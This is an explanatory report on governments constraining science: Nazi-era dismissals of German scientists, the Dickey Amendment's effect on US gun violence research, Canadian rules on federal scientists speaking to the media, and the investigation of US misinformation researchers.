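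In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, the president of the German Physical Society, sent the education ministry a long memorandum that he really meant for the military. He warned that Germany had fallen behind the United States in physics and blamed low budgets, the neglect of theory and professorships awarded on grounds other than merit. Ramsauer wanted money, so he had reason to exaggerate. He also called the struggle against "the Jew Einstein" justified and complained only that it had spread to all of modern theoretical physics. Other physicists, including Heisenberg, wrote Einstein out of the history of relativity. *Compromising with Hitler* (2024) describes this as arguably Heisenberg's greatest compromise with Nazism.

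### Losing people and losing buildings

Strong departments attract both good scientists and money, so it is hard to measure how much a department depends on its people. Waldinger addressed this by using two events that had little to do with how good a department was. The government dismissed scientists mostly because of their ancestry, so some departments lost many people, including more than half the mathematicians at Göttingen, while others lost nobody. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others, largely by chance. Waldinger could therefore compare how research output changed in departments with heavy, light or no losses of each kind.

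Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how far departments typically differ from the average.) If the output of 100 departments followed a bell curve, a department in the middle would drop about eight places in the ranking after losing the scientists and about two after losing the buildings.

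Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data in Waldinger's 2012 draft end. The Allies repealed the civil service law in September 1945, but by then many of the dismissed scientists had settled abroad, and others had died.

The departments' long decline came mainly from hiring weaker people after the dismissals. Professors who stayed did not publish noticeably less after their colleagues had gone. Losing a leading scientist did far more damage than losing an average one, because leading scientists attract other good scientists. Doctoral students in mathematics also did worse when their department had lost professors. The difference in harm between losing scientists and losing buildings might be smaller today, since many fields now depend on equipment that costs far more than a 1930s laboratory.

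Waldinger's comparison leaves out any harm that every department suffered, such as isolation from foreign colleagues, so the total damage to German science was probably larger. The results are also limited as evidence about political capture, because the dismissals were racial persecution and did not arise from a dispute over findings. A dismissed physicist's successor could usually go on teaching the same physics. The estimates therefore show what happens when a department loses people, but not what a field loses when a government bans a result or when scientists keep their jobs but avoid a subject.

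### Finding a post abroad

William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, learned of the dismissals while travelling to Vienna in the spring of 1933. He went home and founded the Academic Assistance Council, which raised money for grants and looked for university posts. It became the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning in 1936. By the end of the war about 2,500 scholars had registered with it, though registering did not guarantee a job. Its secretary, Esther Simpson, handled many of the cases, and the refugees she helped included 16 future Nobel laureates and 74 future fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

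In the United States, the Rockefeller Foundation spent about $1.4 million on roughly 300 refugee scholars between 1933 and 1945. The Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars, founded in New York in 1933, helped 335 of about 6,000 who applied. The totals overlap because the foundation and the committee often shared the cost of a post. The committee paid universities rather than scholars, so a scholar first needed a university willing to make an offer.

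That rule favoured people who already had a reputation. The committee also preferred mature scholars, partly because young Americans with new doctorates could not find work in the Depression and would have resented the competition. Junior researchers had the weakest claim, although they had the most years of work ahead. The refugees' later honours are therefore a poor guide to how well the rescue worked, because the rescuers had picked people who were likely to succeed.

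A job offer did not guarantee a visa. American law capped immigration by country but made an exception for professors who had taught for the two years before they applied. A scholar whom the Nazis had barred from teaching in 1933 could lose that exception by waiting too long to apply. Other refugees needed affidavits of support from relatives in America, and after the war began they also needed guarantees of large cash deposits in American banks. Barely 10 percent of the Jews on the waiting lists could meet these requirements, according to a history that Moser and colleagues cite.

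The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but largely shut out organic chemists. Gertrud Kornfeld, who had studied chemical reactions caused by light in Berlin, failed to find a post in England. She moved to Vienna on a fellowship from an American association of university women, and then to the United States, where she worked for Kodak.

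Of the 93 chemists whom Moser and colleagues traced, 26 found professional work in the United States and 26 in Britain. Six went to Latin America, and five each to Palestine and Turkey. Most of the others worked elsewhere in Europe or in Canada, and fewer than ten have no recorded post abroad. Chemists with a professorship or lectureship probably had better luck finding work than most refugees.

### Patents in the émigrés' fields

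Moser and colleagues also asked whether the émigrés made American inventors more productive. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas émigré physicists often did classified work that left no patents. The US patent office sorts inventions into technology classes, and German and Austrian academic chemists had patents in 166 of them. Those who emigrated to the United States had patented in 60 of these classes but not in the other 106. The economists counted patents by American inventors from 1920 to 1970, excluding the émigrés' own.

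| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before the dismissals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 |
| Classes with patents only by other German or Austrian chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 |

The estimated gain was 75.4 patents per class per year, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes, after adjusting for differences such as each field's age and number of foreign patents.

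This figure would be misleading if the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for exile in America. The second estimate was a gain of 71 percent. They think the first figure is lower partly because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising fields, though errors in measuring which fields the émigrés influenced may also have lowered it.

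The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Only 13 of the 26 émigré chemists held US patents, with 157 patents among them. When the economists allowed each class to follow its own earlier trend, many of the single-year estimates lost statistical significance, although the estimates taken together remained significant. The comparison also does not measure how much Germany lost, since American inventors could gain from an émigré's knowledge without taking anything from the colleagues left behind.

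The gain came from newcomers. Americans who had already patented in the émigrés' fields before 1933 did not become more productive, but about 35 percent more inventors entered those fields than otherwise would have. Three quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés shared patents with 47 co-inventors, who had 8 patents among them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since many of the 47 were probably starting their careers, but 469 of the later patents were only in the émigrés' fields.

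## Gun violence research in the United States after 1996

In 1996 the US Congress added one sentence to a budget law and moved $2.6 million to another purpose. This nearly emptied the field of gun violence research, although Congress had not banned any studies. For more than twenty years afterwards, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, funded very little research on guns.

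The CDC had begun studying gun violence because shootings, like car crashes, follow patterns. Its injury centre counted deaths, looked for what the victims had in common and tested ways to prevent further deaths.

### The Kellermann study and the case against the CDC

In October 1993 the physician Arthur Kellermann and his colleagues published a CDC-funded study of people killed in their own homes. They matched 388 victims from counties in Tennessee, Washington state and Ohio with neighbours of the same sex and race and a similar age, and interviewed people who knew each household. About 45 percent of the victims' homes contained a gun, compared with 36 percent of the neighbours' homes. After adjusting for differences such as drug use and earlier violence, the researchers estimated that the odds of a homicide were 2.7 times as high in a home with a gun.

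The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's largest gun owners' organization, attacked the study, as did some doctors and criminologists. They pointed out that people in danger may buy guns for protection, so the danger could be the reason for the gun rather than its result. Kellermann had adjusted for known violence, but not for threats that nobody mentioned to the interviewers. The study also counted only deaths, so it could not show how often a gun had scared off an attacker. Further research could have tested both objections.

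The critics also said that CDC officials had taken sides, and they had evidence. Mark Rosenberg, who led the injury centre, told a *Washington Post* columnist in 1994 that he wanted Americans to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes, as something dirty, deadly and banned. The CDC also helped pay for a 1995 newsletter that urged readers to picket gun manufacturers. The NRA's lobbying arm described the agency's work in the 1990s as "anti-gun social 'science'" meant to talk Americans out of a right (NRA-ILA, 2023). *CDC Restores Study Acknowledging Self-Defense Gun Use Buried During Biden Era* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes a remark about hating guns from Deborah Prothrow-Stith, but she was a Harvard professor, not a CDC official.

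Congress had a fair reason to act on the newsletter, because a federal agency should not use public money to campaign against something that many taxpayers regard as a constitutional right. The Justice Department was also already funding research on gun crime. But Rosenberg's opinions did not make Kellermann's figures wrong, and Congress could have stopped the advocacy by auditing the grants.

### What the Dickey Amendment did and did not forbid

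The NRA wanted Congress to abolish the injury centre. When that failed, Jay Dickey, a junior Republican representative from Arkansas, added a rider (an extra provision) to a spending bill with the NRA's support. Under the rider, no CDC money for injury prevention "may be used to advocate or promote gun control".

The Dickey Amendment clearly forbade grants for campaigns to pass gun laws. It did not forbid anyone to count shootings, study their causes, test a gun lock or publish the results. Congress left a large area between the two undefined. For example, reporting that a study found fewer murders in states that require a permit to buy a gun was research. But medical papers often end with a recommendation, and advising other states to require permits might count as promoting gun control. A hostile member of Congress could argue that reporting the finding also promoted gun control.

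Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injury research, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* notes. Congress later returned the $2.6 million for work on traumatic brain injury. The CDC therefore lost no money overall, but its officials could see that firearm research had led to the cut.

### How the chilling effect spread

CDC officials had to decide what the rider meant. Misreading it could endanger all their other work on falls, burns and car crashes, while turning down a gun study risked little. The agency stopped funding nearly all gun studies, although the law did not require it to. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that the CDC asked researchers it funded to warn it before they published anything on firearms, and that it then passed the warnings to the NRA.

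Researchers faced a similar choice, because university scientists in public health often depend on federal grants for their own salaries and those of their assistants. Senior researchers could switch to another kind of injury, and they had good reason to steer students away from guns. The field trained fewer new researchers because it had fewer people to teach them. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* describes how exceptional it was for a line of firearm researchers to continue from mentor to student and beyond. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, wrote in 2013 that no more than a dozen experienced researchers in the country had made gun violence their main subject.

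In 2009 a study funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, linked carrying a gun to a higher risk of being shot in an assault. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the NIH. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama told the NIH and the CDC that the wording allowed research on the causes of gun violence. The NIH invited proposals and spent more than $11 million on related projects from 2014 to 2017, but the CDC still held back. Obama asked Congress for an extra $10 million for the CDC's gun research in each budget from 2014 to 2017, and Congress refused every time, according to Vice's *The gun lobby is suffocating firearm research*.

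The CDC and the NIH worked under restrictions with nearly the same wording, so the wording alone cannot explain why the CDC stopped funding gun research. The CDC had already lost money over that research and had nearly lost its injury centre, while gun research was a tiny part of the NIH's budget.

Some federal work on gun violence continued after the rider passed. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, kept funding studies of policing and gun crime, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. The CDC also kept counting gun deaths. But suicides, which make up more than half of those deaths, did not fit well into the institute's programme, which focused on crime.

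### Stark and Shah's comparison with other causes of death

David Stark and Nigam Shah, in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017), estimated how far gun violence research had fallen behind. For each of 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014, they counted the papers in MEDLINE, an index of medical journals, and added up the grants in a database of federally funded projects, both from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted a line across all 30 causes to predict a cause's funding from its death rate, and another to predict its number of papers. They used logarithms so that heart disease and cancer would not dominate the results.

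| Gun violence, 2004 to 2015 | Expected from the death rate | Actual | Actual as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Papers in medical journals | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Gun violence had the fewest papers and the second-least funding relative to its death rate. Falls had the least funding, although no law discouraged research on them. As Stark and Shah acknowledge, injuries in general get little research money, so the Dickey Amendment cannot explain the whole gap. It probably explains part of it, because car crashes and poisonings are also injuries and both did much better than gun violence on these measures.

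Their comparison of guns with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was weak. They wrote that guns killed about as many people as sepsis, but that gun research received 0.7 percent as much money as sepsis research. The Trace (2017), a news site that covers guns, reported that this angered critics. Death certificates often name the underlying disease rather than the sepsis that followed, so the official count of sepsis deaths is too low. MEDLINE also omits much of criminologists' and economists' work on guns.

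Two papers tracked gun research over time, which a single comparison across causes of death cannot do. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared papers on young people and guns with papers on other leading causes of death, before and after the rider. The number of papers on guns grew less than expected between 1991 and 2010. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that research declined for about a decade, starting around the turn of the century. The decline affected the social sciences as well as medicine, which suggests that the rider was not the only cause. Gun murders had dropped sharply in the 1990s, and interest in the subject may have dropped with them.

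NRA-ILA (2018) argued that a lack of federal money had not held the field back, since researchers had published many studies anyway. The well-known gun researchers Philip Cook and John Donohue had conceded part of this point. But when the research organisation RAND reviewed the effects of gun laws that year, only 62 studies met its standard for showing cause and effect, a small number for a subject on which every state legislates.

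### What foundations and California paid for

Wintemute kept his centre at Davis open with more than $1 million of his own money, according to The Trace (2025). In 2016 California's legislature approved $5 million over five years for a state research centre on firearm violence, and the university put Wintemute in charge of it.

The largest private funding came from the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife, Laura, says it helped create the collaborative in 2018. Nonprofit Quarterly described a planned $50 million fund, with RAND handling daily operations and an advisory committee overseeing the grants. By the time it wound down, the fund had awarded more than $33 million to 74 projects, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Arnold Ventures also supported RAND's reviews of gun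 laws, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation added $4.7 million, according to RAND's *Foundation Grants Support Gun Policy Research* (2023).

The collaborative's awards averaged about $4 million a year, and California's first grant added $1 million a year. Together they came to less than 5 percent of the roughly $117 million a year that Stark and Shah's line predicts. The consultancy Health Management Associates, using a different method, estimated in 2021 that a full federal programme would cost about $100 million a year. The grants came some twenty years after the rider, too late for scientists who had already chosen other subjects.

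### Dickey's change of mind and the return of federal money

Dickey and Rosenberg had been opponents in 1996 but later became friends. In July 2012, a week after a gunman killed 12 people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, they wrote a joint article in the *Washington Post* calling for research on preventing gun injuries. They compared it with road safety research, which had saved many lives without taking away anyone's car. Dickey later said he regretted his amendment's effect on research, but he had left Congress in 2001, and Congress was still renewing the amendment when he died in 2017.

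In February 2018 a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The next month Congress stated in a report accompanying its spending law that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence, but it kept the rider and added no money. Democrats won the House of Representatives that November, and in December 2019 both parties agreed on $25 million for research in the 2020 budget, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. President Trump signed the spending bill. The rider stayed in force, so Republicans could support research without dropping their ban on advocacy.

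According to The Trace, federal agencies had spent more than $137 million on gun violence research since 2020 by January 2025, compared with nearly $25 million in the five years before 2020. Hundreds of scholars attended the field's third annual conference in December 2024. Wintemute said that many of the younger scholars had no idea what was coming, and predicted that the federal money would disappear.

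### Money without staff in 2025 and 2026

The administration that took office in January 2025 started with staff. That April it laid off more than 2,400 CDC employees as part of wider cuts to federal health and science work. In NPR (2025), one dismissed employee estimated that the CDC's violence prevention division lost about two thirds of its staff, or about 100 people. The University of Michigan Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention puts the loss at about three quarters, and adds that dozens of people also left the unit that runs the CDC's database of gun deaths and injuries.

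The health department wanted to move work on non-infectious conditions from the CDC to a new agency so the CDC could concentrate on infections. The department told NPR that the reorganization would leave it "better positioned to execute on Congress's statutory intent". Gun-rights groups welcomed the cuts for a different reason. Alan Gottlieb, founder of the Second Amendment Foundation, said in the group's *SAF Applauds Administration Cuts to CDC ‘Gun Violence’ Staff* (2025) that the government had stopped treating gun ownership as a "communicable disease".

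The White House budget office also froze the CDC's 2025 money for firearm research. According to *Senate and House committees reject plan to eliminate CDC Injury Center*, it released the money on 20 August, about six weeks before the budget year ended. The House Appropriations Committee then proposed no money for 2026. In *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025), the gun control group Giffords counted this as a $25 million cut, while the committee's Democrats counted only the CDC's half. The final agreement, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, kept $12.5 million for the CDC and continued the NIH's share.

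The injury centre had few staff left to spend the money. Moura (2025), in *CDC layoffs cripple national injury and overdose tracking*, put the remaining staff at about 250 of 700 in October 2025. Congress soon reversed layoffs made during that autumn's government shutdown, so some may have returned. But the Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) found in August 2026 that several programmes funded by Congress still lacked the staff to function, including rape prevention, which is in the same division as gun violence. In October 2026 the CDC was still hiring more slowly than other health agencies, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026).

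Private funders did not fill the gap this time either. RAND ended both its gun research programmes, and its collaborative made what were probably its last awards in November 2025. Andrew Morral, who led both programmes, said that federal cuts had increased competition for private grants and that few donors would risk the trouble that gun research might bring them. The Trace's *What cutting gun violence prevention research really means* reported that New Jersey's governor proposed cutting funding for the state's gun research centre by a third in 2025. The centre nevertheless raised its yearly grants from around $700,000 to $1.1 million after applications rose sharply (New Jersey Gun Violence Research Center, 2026).

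Both parties have also fought over what the CDC tells the public. The CDC's website used to give a range of 60,000 to 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year, which it attributed to a 2013 report. The top figure comes from a telephone survey by the criminologist Gary Kleck, in which just over 1 percent of respondents described such a use, so a few false answers could greatly inflate the estimate. Under President Biden, the CDC removed the range after gun-control advocates objected. In emails obtained by The Reload, a news site on gun policy, one advocate said Kleck's estimate had been debunked, but also complained that it hindered new gun laws.

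American Rifleman's *CDC Restores Basic Armed Citizen Data* (2026) reported that the CDC had restored the range by 24 August 2026. By then the Trump administration had removed an advisory on gun violence by Biden's surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, from the health department's website. NRA-ILA (2026) welcomed both changes. It also quoted the 2013 report, which gives a higher range for national surveys, from about 500,000 to more than 3 million uses a year.

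## Rules on what Canadian government scientists could say

American gun researchers mostly worked at universities and depended on federal grants. Canada's federal scientists are government employees, so the government could use workplace rules to limit what they said in public. Stephen Harper's Conservative government, which took office in February 2006, used such rules to control which scientists spoke to reporters, when they spoke and often what they said. The best-known disputes were about research already published in scientific journals.

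### Interviews by permission

In November 2007 Environment Canada, the federal environment department, put its communications staff in charge of all media interviews with its scientists. Scientists had previously answered reporters freely, but now they needed approval from the media relations office, and a media officer often sat in on the interview. Several other departments adopted the same model, according to *The Big Chill* (2013), a report by the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, the largest union of federal scientists. Media officers shadowed the scientists who attended the International Polar Year conference in Montreal in April 2012.

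Officials kept the government geologist Scott Dallimore from giving interviews about a flood that swept across northern Canada 13,000 years ago. They also kept Kristi Miller from discussing her study of salmon deaths, and David Tarasick from discussing his work on the ozone layer. All three studies had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so other scientists could read and check them. Canada's rules were milder in this respect than the later halt on US AI evaluation reports, which affected publication itself. But few members of the public read scientific journals, and a reporter who cannot reach the author may turn to someone who knows less. One scientist in the union's survey imagined that after an undersea earthquake off the Canadian coast, reporters would phone someone outside government because the government's specialist, who would have the data, would need permission to speak.

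### The request to interview Max Bothwell

On 8 May 2014, the news agency The Canadian Press asked to interview Max Bothwell, a federal scientist in British Columbia. Bothwell had just co-written a paper on the origins of "rock snot", an alga that covers riverbeds. Global News' *Trying to get Environment Canada to talk about rock snot* traces the request through 110 pages of emails, which The Canadian Press later obtained under Canada's access-to-information law.

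The acting manager of media relations asked staff to prepare answers to the reporter's questions and planned to schedule the interview once the answers were approved. To speed things up, Bothwell offered to look for the approved answers from an earlier interview. Staff also searched for them, apparently without success, and had to start again. Many hours after the request, a communications adviser sent draft answers to a director general for approval and explained that media relations was negotiating with the agency "to buy us more time". Sixteen communications staff took part in the exchange, and the emails referred to an "approved interview script". The agency's story appeared across the country without an interview with Bothwell.

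Calvin Sandborn, a lawyer at the University of Victoria, thought that officials tightly controlled subjects that were sensitive for the oil and gas industry, such as climate change. One page in the file attributed the algal blooms to climate change, but that is weak evidence of a motive. The emails that Global News quotes show officials delaying the interview, but they include no order to suppress a finding.

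Officials were just as slow with subjects that had no obvious political importance. In March 2012 the *Ottawa Citizen* asked the National Research Council about a study of falling snow it was running with NASA. *Closed government*, in Maclean's, reports that 11 staff exchanged dozens of emails and then sent technical details about equipment, but never agreed to an interview. Sandborn's explanation fits the case of Phil Thomas better, who studied toxic substances in fur-bearing animals near Alberta's oil sands. Thomas secretly coached a reporter from The Narwhal, an environmental news site, to submit questions that only Thomas could answer. Officials refused the interview months later.

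### The case for central control

Gary Goodyear, the minister of state for science, rejected the premise of the accusations and said that the government gave "significant access to federal scientists" (The Narwhal, 2013). In a December 2012 news report reposted on the blog Democracy Astray (2012), a government spokesperson said that officials granted more than 90 percent of requests to interview scientists. Even if accurate, that figure could include interviews that came too late for reporters to use.

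The government's better argument was based on how parliamentary democracy works. Canadian ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, and voters can remove them. The government's Communications Policy therefore made ministers the government's main spokespersons. A fisheries scientist who tells a radio audience that a new regulation will harm salmon is disputing an elected minister's policy with the authority of the minister's own department. If the scientist is wrong, the minister still has to answer for the confusion. Officials also said that media officers protected scientists from misquotation, although one Environment Canada employee with 20 years' service told the union they knew of no colleague who had been misquoted.

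This argument supports limits on what scientists say about policy, but not on how they explain a prehistoric flood, since that doesn't commit a minister to anything. In the union's survey, 61 percent of scientists wanted the government to share findings with restrictions in certain cases, such as national security, and 37 percent wanted no restrictions.

### What scientists told their union

The union hired the polling company Environics to survey its scientists in June 2013. Environics invited 15,398 people and 4,069 took part, a response rate of 26 percent.

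| Answers in the 2013 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% |
| Could not publicly raise a danger to health, safety or the environment without fear of retaliation | 86% |
| Had been kept from answering a question from the public or media in the past five years | 37% |
| Had often or sometimes been asked to leave out or change information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |
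| Knew of cases where political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment | 50% |

The union gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but that figure is valid only if respondents were a random sample. Scientists who felt silenced had more reason to answer, and the union had an interest in the result. A union official told CityNews that the union's broader surveys usually got a fraction of this response rate (*Government scientists feel muzzled, advice ignored, according to union survey*, 2013). The high response rate made the survey more representative than most union polls, but it may also have reflected how angry the scientists were.

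The 37 percent amounts to about 1,500 people. Even if officials had never blocked any of the scientists who did not answer the survey, they would have blocked about a tenth of all those invited to take it.

The other percentages are harder to interpret. Scientists were asked whether they could speak to the media "freely and without constraints", and employees of many organisations would say no. The half who knew of harmful interference may all have heard about the same few cases. The 24 percent includes requests from businesses, advocacy groups and other departments. For managers and political staff alone, the figure was 19 percent. Nobody had run a comparable survey before Harper took office, so this one could not measure how much had changed.

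Some scientists linked the interview rules to budget cuts. One wrote that if the government disliked the results of research on climate or the oil sands, "the solution is to reduce staffing". The union PIPSC calculates in *A science roadmap for Canada's future* that federal spending on in-house science, adjusted for inflation, fell from 6.3 billion Canadian dollars in 2010–11 to 4.8 billion in 2014–15, and that about 4,000 of 39,000 jobs disappeared. The government also withdrew from the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario, where scientists studied pollution by adding pollutants to whole lakes. But it was cutting spending in most departments to reduce the deficit, so the cuts alone are weak evidence that it was punishing unwelcome findings.

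### What the Information Commissioner confirmed

In February 2013 Sandborn's law clinic and the advocacy group Democracy Watch complained to Suzanne Legault, the Information Commissioner, who enforces the access-to-information law and reports to Parliament. Legault opened an investigation that March and finished it on 28 February 2018, more than two years after Harper lost power.

According to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2017-2018 Annexes*, Legault found that the written policies were consistent with the principles of public access, but that departments did not apply them in a way that met the public's need for information. National Observer's *Harper government broke its own rules by muzzling scientists, investigation finds* (2018) reports that this was true of six of the seven bodies Legault examined, and that the complaint against the seventh, the Department of National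 Defence, was not well founded. Legault also saw fear among the public servants who took part in the investigation, and judged it consistent with the "chill" in the union's survey.

The findings are useful support for the survey because Harper's government had appointed Legault and the investigation did not depend on who chose to fill in a questionnaire. But they do not confirm that political interference had endangered anyone's health or that the refusals came from ministers. The investigation covered 2002 to 2014, including four years before Harper, and the wording of the main policy hardly changed in that time. The evidence that practice became stricter under Harper comes mainly from Environment Canada's 2007 policy and scientists' recollections.

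Some of the resistance may have come from career officials. Jake Enwright, a former spokesman for one of Harper's ministers, said after the findings came out that he "literally had to fight" public servants to let a scientist speak.

### The right to speak after 2015

The union's survey helped make the treatment of scientists an issue in the 2015 election. Justin Trudeau's Liberals promised to end the restrictions and won on 19 October. On 6 November the new minister for innovation and science, Navdeep Bains, declared federal scientists free to speak to the media, and in May 2016 the government rescinded the old Communications Policy.

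A later minister could have withdrawn Bains's statement as easily as he issued it, so the union sought protection in its contracts. In December 2016 it reached tentative collective agreements with the Treasury Board Secretariat, which bargains for the government as an employer. The agreements recognised scientists' right to speak about their research and required departments with ten or more scientists to adopt a scientific integrity policy. To remove such a clause, a government has to renegotiate the contract or ask Parliament to override it. Contracts expire and a new government could bargain for different terms, so the office of Scott Brison, the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, overstated the protection when it said the agreements made sure that "no future government could repeat these attacks".

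In 2017 Trudeau appointed the medical researcher Mona Nemer as Chief Science Advisor, to advise on how to make government science public. Nemer's office, the union and the Treasury Board Secretariat then wrote the *Model Policy on Scientific Integrity*, which they published in July 2018 for departments to adopt or adapt. It lets scientists discuss their research "without approval or pre-approval". They should tell a manager about a planned talk beforehand, and about a short-notice interview afterwards, but only for the manager's information. A paper needs approval only if it explicitly comments on or discusses federal policy, and a manager who refuses must give reasons in writing. The model policy thus reflects the argument about ministers' responsibility for policy, but leaves scientists free to explain their findings.

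The contracts take precedence over the model policy, and any mandatory Treasury Board rule that conflicts with the policy overrides it. Federal employees whose contracts lack the clause therefore have weaker protection.

In September 2017 Legault recommended going further by making the Chief Science Advisor independent of the executive and checking whether public servants felt confident about speaking. Brison replied with a list of existing measures. Legault noted that his letter contained "no firm commitments" to carry out the recommendations.

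### How well the protections have held

The union surveyed its scientists again in 2017, and 3,025 of 16,377 responded. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* reports that 53 percent said they still could not speak freely to the media, down from 90 percent, and that 73 percent still feared retaliation for raising a danger in public, down from 86 percent. One in five said that officials had kept them from answering a question since the 2015 election. The 2013 figure was 37 percent, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier question covered five years and the later one less than two. Some respondents blamed middle managers who had kept to the old rules.

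The union's later report compares how many scientists had received requests to change or leave out findings for non-scientific reasons.

| Source of the request | 2013 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political staff | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| Business or industry | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Managers and supervisors | 22% | 13% | 13% |

The fall between 2013 and 2017 is large enough to suggest a real change, though the respondents in all these surveys were self-selected. The rise in political requests by 2024 is much less certain, because the number of scientists who reported them went from 144 to 152, and most of the increase in the percentage comes from fewer people answering. The union also says that the Treasury Board Secretariat threatened in 2024 to leave the joint committee that oversees the integrity policies. It says officials were using fears of foreign espionage to bring back controls on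 all publications, though it accepts that those fears are valid in a few areas.

The government has collected little evidence of its own on whether its integrity policies work. *Achievements, challenges, and future directions* (2026), from the Office of the Chief Science Advisor, reports that all 25 departments and agencies that need an integrity policy have one, and that 19 had carried out at least 80 percent of the required measures by March 2025. But 21 of the 25 had no plan in place to monitor whether their policy worked, and only one reported surveying employees as part of such monitoring.

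The Office of the Chief Science Advisor's *Model Policy on Scientific Integrity*, updated in February 2026, keeps scientists' right to speak without approval. It slightly tightens the rules on publication. Scientists must now submit drafts to a manager or other staff for review before sending them to a publisher, whereas the 2018 version said only that they "should" forward them. Managers still cannot block a paper that makes no explicit comment on federal policy, and a paper that merely discusses policy no longer needs approval. The update also lets departments decide whether to investigate an alleged breach, whereas the 2018 version required an investigation.

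No change of governing party has tested these protections, because the Liberals also won the elections of 2019, 2021 and 2025. But The Narwhal reported in 2026 that the government was proposing changes that could shield some emails and text messages from the access-to-information system, which reporters had used to obtain the emails about Bothwell. The right to speak also does not protect scientists' jobs from budget cuts. In November, *Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts* (Macdonald, 2026) described a four-year programme of cuts worth 54 billion Canadian dollars across most departments.

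On 27 November 2026 hundreds of union members rallied in Ottawa against Bill C-39, which would shorten environmental assessments of major projects. PIPSC's *Hundreds of federal professionals rally against C-39 as government cuts expertise* (2026) warns that the bill could leave scientists with less time and independence to assess risks. The union also says other parts of the bill threaten collective bargaining, through which scientists won their right to speak.

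## Misinformation research under congressional investigation

American misinformation researchers study how false and misleading claims spread online. Their field grew quickly after Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 election, but it was still small when House Republicans began investigating it in 2023. Unlike the government employees restricted in Canada, most of these researchers worked for universities and nonprofits, and the first officials to pressure them belonged to the party that did not hold the White House.

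The Stanford Internet Observatory opened in June 2019 with $5 million from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. The University of Washington started its Center for an Informed Public the same year with $5 million from the Knight Foundation, which supports journalism. In 2021 the National Science Foundation awarded the two centres about $3 million. Besides elections, the observatory researched child safety, platforms' policies on self-harm, and technologies that protect privacy, according to its *Background on the SIO’s Projects on Social Media*.

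### How the partnership reported posts

The two centres joined the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab to form the Election Integrity Partnership on 26 July 2020, 100 days before the presidential election. According to the partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), the four organisations wanted researchers, election officials, government agencies and social media companies to exchange information as rumours spread.

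The partnership's analysts, mostly undergraduates, looked for rumours about voting, such as claims that someone had thrown ballots into a dumpster. They opened a case file, or "ticket", for each one in the kind of software that IT departments use to track repairs. Outsiders could also send tips, and the partnership invited both political parties to do so. If a post seemed to seriously break a platform's election rules, the analysts sometimes shared the ticket with that platform, which decided what to do.

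DiResta (2026) writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that platforms took no action about two thirds of the time. Renée DiResta was the observatory's research manager and helped lead the project. She adds that when platforms did act, they mostly added labels, and that nearly everything they took down was a violent threat, a phishing attempt or a fake official account. According to *The Long Fuse*, platforms labelled 21 percent of the links the partnership reported, removed 13 percent and put 1 percent behind a warning. Removals therefore made up more than a third of the actions, a larger share than DiResta's account suggests.

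The same four organisations and others then ran the Virality Project, which tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines for several months in 2021. It sent few tickets to platforms and mainly briefed health officials so they could answer public concerns.

### The charge of censorship by proxy

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from suppressing lawful speech, including by coercing a private company to suppress it. Critics said the partnership gave officials a way around this rule because an agency could pass its complaints to a university, which could then pass them to Facebook.

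Their best evidence was an email of 31 July 2020, which Fox News attributes to a director at the Atlantic Council's lab. According to the email, as quoted by The Maine Wire, the partners had set up the project "at the request of DHS/CISA" and were in weekly contact. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps protect elections. Election officials could also send tips through a centre that CISA funded, and some tickets included recommendations that platforms remove posts. Alex Stamos, the observatory's director, had said publicly that the partnership was doing work that the government lacked the money and legal authority to do itself.

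The Virality Project gave critics another argument when it emailed Twitter a list of material that might make people hesitate to get vaccinated. The list included true stories of vaccine side effects, which the project conceded were not clearly misinformation. A platform that acted on this advice could have hidden accurate information.

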